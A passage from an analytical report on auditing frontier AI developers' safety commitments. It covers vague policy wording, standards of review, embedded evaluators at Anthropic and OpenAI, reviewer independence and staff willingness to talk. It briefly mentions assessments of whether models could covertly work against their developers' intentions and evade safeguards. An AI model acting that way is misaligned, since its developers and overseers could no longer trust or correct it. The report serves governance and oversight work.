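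Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the delay but harder to accept for the missing techniques, which can change a verdict. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt would record a score of 20%, but a user who makes ten attempts and can recognise a correct answer would have about an 89% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A reviewer should therefore rerun the test with the missing techniques before accepting that leaving them out made little difference.

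Self-reporting works only for gaps that a company notices. The missing filters went unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An outside reviewer who tested the filters on a sample of all traffic might have missed the problem too, because contractors' conversations may have been a small share of the total. Listing every route into the models and testing each one would have been better, but the list would have had to be complete, and Anthropic's own risk assessment had left out the contractors' route.

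### Right, reasonable or properly reached

A reviewer can test whether a verdict is right, whether a careful person could reasonably have reached it on the evidence available, and whether the developer reached it by a proper process. Anthropic's February verdict on automated research gets a different result on each test.

| Standard | Main evidence | Result for the February verdict |
|---|---|---|
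| Right | Independent tests and later events | Probably met, since METR agreed that the risk was very low |
| Reasonable | What the developer knew when it decided | Doubtful, since METR found even the additional private evidence insufficient |
| Proper process | Records of how the developer decided | Mixed, since Anthropic carried out a survey and an internal review, but the survey had leading wording and one-sided follow-up |

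The correctness of a developer's verdict matters most to the public, but reviewers often can't determine it. Judging developers on correctness may also reward a lucky guess, or unfairly penalize a careful developer for missing a danger that no available test could have revealed.

Under a reasonableness standard, the reviewer judges the developer on what it knew or should have found out, which avoids both problems. Financial auditors apply the same standard to estimates. Its weakness is that vague wording widens the range of reasonable verdicts. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a model would "significantly help", a developer can choose the convenient answer every time and never fail. The reviewer then has to look at several verdicts together, as auditors do when they check estimates for bias.

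A process standard is the easiest to apply, because the reviewer needs no opinion about biology or AI research, but also the easiest to meet without improving anything. A company that had already decided on a release could still hold the meeting, record one token objection and collect every signature. Process findings are more informative when they concern something that could have changed the verdict, such as a survey that didn't offer "very unlikely" as an answer.

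The standard for compliance should depend on the wording of the commitment. If a developer promises to consult its safety committee, a reviewer can find a breach just by checking whether it did. A developer that promises "sufficient" safeguards has broken its commitment if they plainly fail, even if it followed a good process. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Under a commitment in those words, a developer could be right about the risk and still fall short if it didn't give a strong argument.

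## Who does the reviewing, with what access and independence

A system card can show which reading of a clause a developer used, but it rarely shows when the developer chose that reading, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrated. A reviewer needs internal records to find that out. Public documents may also omit the evidence behind a verdict. METR noted, for example, that Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

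### Records that date a reading

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer could use into four tiers. They designed the tiers for compliance reviews in general, but each can also help show how and when a developer chose its interpretation of a vague requirement.

| Tier | Examples | What it could show about a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management | Who had authority to interpret the clause, and perhaps when the board discussed it |
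| Procedural: how it puts its policies into practice | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Which definition staff worked to, and when someone approved it |
| Operational: what staff do from day to day | Interviews, message threads, meetings the reviewer attends | Whether staff understood the clause differently before the results came in |
| Technical: the models and the systems around them | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | When the results arrived, and whether they were right |

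A reviewer usually needs more than one document to spot a late reading, because the problem is the order of events. In the earlier example, the invented company defined "likely" as at least 80% well before its forecasters reached 60% on 1 March. If it had approved the same memo on 3 March, the memo would have looked just as official. A reviewer would also need the date of the forecast to see that the company had chosen its definition after learning that a lower threshold would trigger the duty.

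Message threads and interviews could reveal more than the dates, such as an engineer's objection that everyone had assumed "likely" meant more than 50%. But adopting an interpretation late isn't proof of bad faith, since a developer may not consider a question until it comes up with a real model. The reviewer should then ask whether the developer's reasons would have been equally good if the results had been the opposite.

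In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues suggest, the reviewer sees only structural sources. If a developer settled on an interpretation after seeing its test results, the reviewer would find out only if the board had discussed it. The middle option adds procedural documents and staff interviews. That seems the minimum for checking an interpretation, though the reviewer would also need the dates of the main test results. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who know a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

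Developers have security reasons for limiting reviewers' access. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping documents in a supervised reading room and logging every file a reviewer opens. A memo about what "likely" means is also much less useful to a thief than model weights or training methods, so security is a weak reason for withholding it.

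### How much a review can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all carry out such assessments, helped write it.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take even fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company deceived them about anything material.

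Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level in practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Suppose a company says it has always read a clause in a certain way. A reviewer at AAL-1 might do little more than repeat the statement. At AAL-2, the reviewer could compare it with dated emails and interviews. The reviewer could rule out a backdated memo or a withheld message thread only at AAL-4. For now, a reviewer can honestly report only that the available records contain no sign that the company adopted the reading later than it claims.

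Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a vague clause should therefore lapse when the developer rewrites the clause or adopts a new definition.

### Accountants, lawyers and AI evaluators

Someone reviewing an interpretation has to work out what a text requires and judge technical evidence about AI, and few organisations have both skills. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues compared several kinds of reviewer on related criteria.

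| Reviewer | Experience of compliance reviews | AI expertise | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | High | Low | High |
| AI evaluation groups, such as METR and Apollo Research | Low | High | Medium |
| Law firms | Medium | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |

A law firm may be more useful for a framework full of disputed wording than its "medium" rating in the first column suggests, because that column doesn't quite rate the ability to interpret obligations. Accountants have long experience of testing whether a company follows its procedures, but lawyers routinely choose between two readings of an ambiguous sentence. The low rating for evaluation groups is somewhat out of date, because METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, though mostly for adequacy.

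Resolving the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute needed both legal and technical skills. A lawyer could work out whether the safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy. If they were, an evaluator could judge whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to show that the model lacked that autonomy.

Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation group for a more ambitious review. The main danger of a mixed team is that nobody takes responsibility for the result. The evaluators might test the model against a definition they assume the lawyers have approved, while the lawyers assume the definition is a technical matter. One member of the team should therefore sign off on the interpretation of each disputed clause.

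When lawyers take part in a review, attorney-client privilege can protect sensitive communications and findings. Staff may then speak more freely, but the company could also use the privilege to keep an unwelcome finding private.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of some Risk Reports on models past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold, so it could also avoid the review by reading "dramatic acceleration" narrowly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request a review is valuable because it doesn't depend on that decision.

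In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation, a more ambitious form of review. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models in training, follow decisions about those models, speak directly to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

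Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under this wording, a company could choose either an auditor, who could check whether it followed its framework, or an evaluator, who might only test its models.

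In October, Anthropic began giving METR the promised access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

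Anthropic planned three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. METR was in the top tier, while the biosecurity organisation SecureBio started in the lowest, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report.

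The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a commercial concern but also a safety concern if faster progress is dangerous. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

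METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

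The findings are inconclusive because the range extends well below two. METR's baseline period might also differ from the one Anthropic's threshold requires. But if Anthropic accepted Cotra's reading and the public version of its next Risk Report omitted important information, the report would need an outside review.

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. In August, Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding that factor as "plausible". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell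 from it how close the company thought it was to doubling its speed.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research would examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR would assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire would analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and would also publish its findings.

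None of these tasks involves checking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. The assessors might come across evidence of how the company interpreted a clause, but ITPro does not describe any of them as looking for it.

Their access was also narrower than many researchers had expected. In September, Altman had promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI had not pre-approved approached Apollo's assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

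OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally.

"Employee-like access" is a vague commitment. Few employees can read everything in a large company, so a ban on some files doesn't obviously breach it. But few employees can talk only to approved colleagues and read none of their messages, so those restrictions are harder to reconcile with the phrase. They also limit access to the operational sources most likely to reveal an interpretation adopted late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers it plausible that OpenAI's arrangement met its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge.

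Reviewers also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. An agent searching for dramatic misbehaviour may overlook a question about wording, such as a short message about what "deployed" means.

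### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

METR accepts no payment from developers for this work, but its *Featured Research* page discloses that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided it with access and tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR depends on donations. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to grant it access. An evaluator that harshly criticises one company might worry that the next will choose a different evaluator.

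Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to tell whether Accenture meets these criteria. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system" for funding independent evaluation.

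Credit ratings are a warning about letting companies choose and pay their reviewers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A stricter agency risked losing business to a competitor. Homewood and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI reviews, because auditors want to keep large clients, although they also have a reputation to protect. Vague wording would make leniency easier, since a reviewer could choose a generous reading of "sufficient" without misreporting any facts.

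One remedy is to license reviewers and let a public body revoke their licences. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. They also want disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor. OpenAI has adopted similar measures on a smaller scale. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and resolving disputes.

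Licensing deters lenient reviews only if the licensing body can recognise them. For example, an auditor might stand to lose $2 million a year by criticising a client and hold a licence worth $30 million. If a lenient review carries a 10% chance of losing the licence, its expected cost is $3 million, so the auditor does better by being honest. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and the auditor does better by being lenient. A vague clause lowers the chance of detection because the auditor can defend a generous reading as reasonable. The licensing body would therefore need rules for interpreting vague commitments as well as rules on conflicts of interest.

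Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that third parties have valuable roles to play, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. A licence wouldn't solve that problem. An evaluator can still help by pressing a developer to make its claims more specific, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic, but this is closer to improving the criteria than to auditing against them.

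### What staff will tell a reviewer

Even a well-funded and independent reviewer depends on employees, who may know things nobody wrote down. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or have a financial interest in a successful release.

The fear of retaliation became more concrete in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to the NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). Korbak, who had been the technical point of contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni also linked his dismissal to his contact with outside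 evaluators, and said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had repeatedly violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter to its safety leadership, which urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. Outsiders have not seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts.

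The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to reviewers, whichever account is right. An employee who remembers that a team changed its reading of a clause after a bad test result may be unsure whether telling an evaluator would count as mishandling sensitive information. The three former employees, who are not neutral witnesses, warned that their colleagues had become afraid.

A company can reduce this fear by specifying what employees may tell reviewers, protecting those who speak, and allowing private interviews, which METR had proposed in October. Anonymous surveys could help too. But OpenAI requires assessors to involve the company before talking in depth to employees it has not approved, which would make it hard for those employees to raise a concern in confidence.

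The reviewer should also choose whom to interview. Suppose 40 people worked on a release decision, three of them know that the company changed its interpretation of a requirement late in the process, and the reviewer has time for ten interviews. Picking ten people at random gives the reviewer about a 59% chance of interviewing at least one of the three, but the chance could be zero if the company picks them. Even an interviewee who knows about the change may not mention it if the reviewer can't offer them protection.
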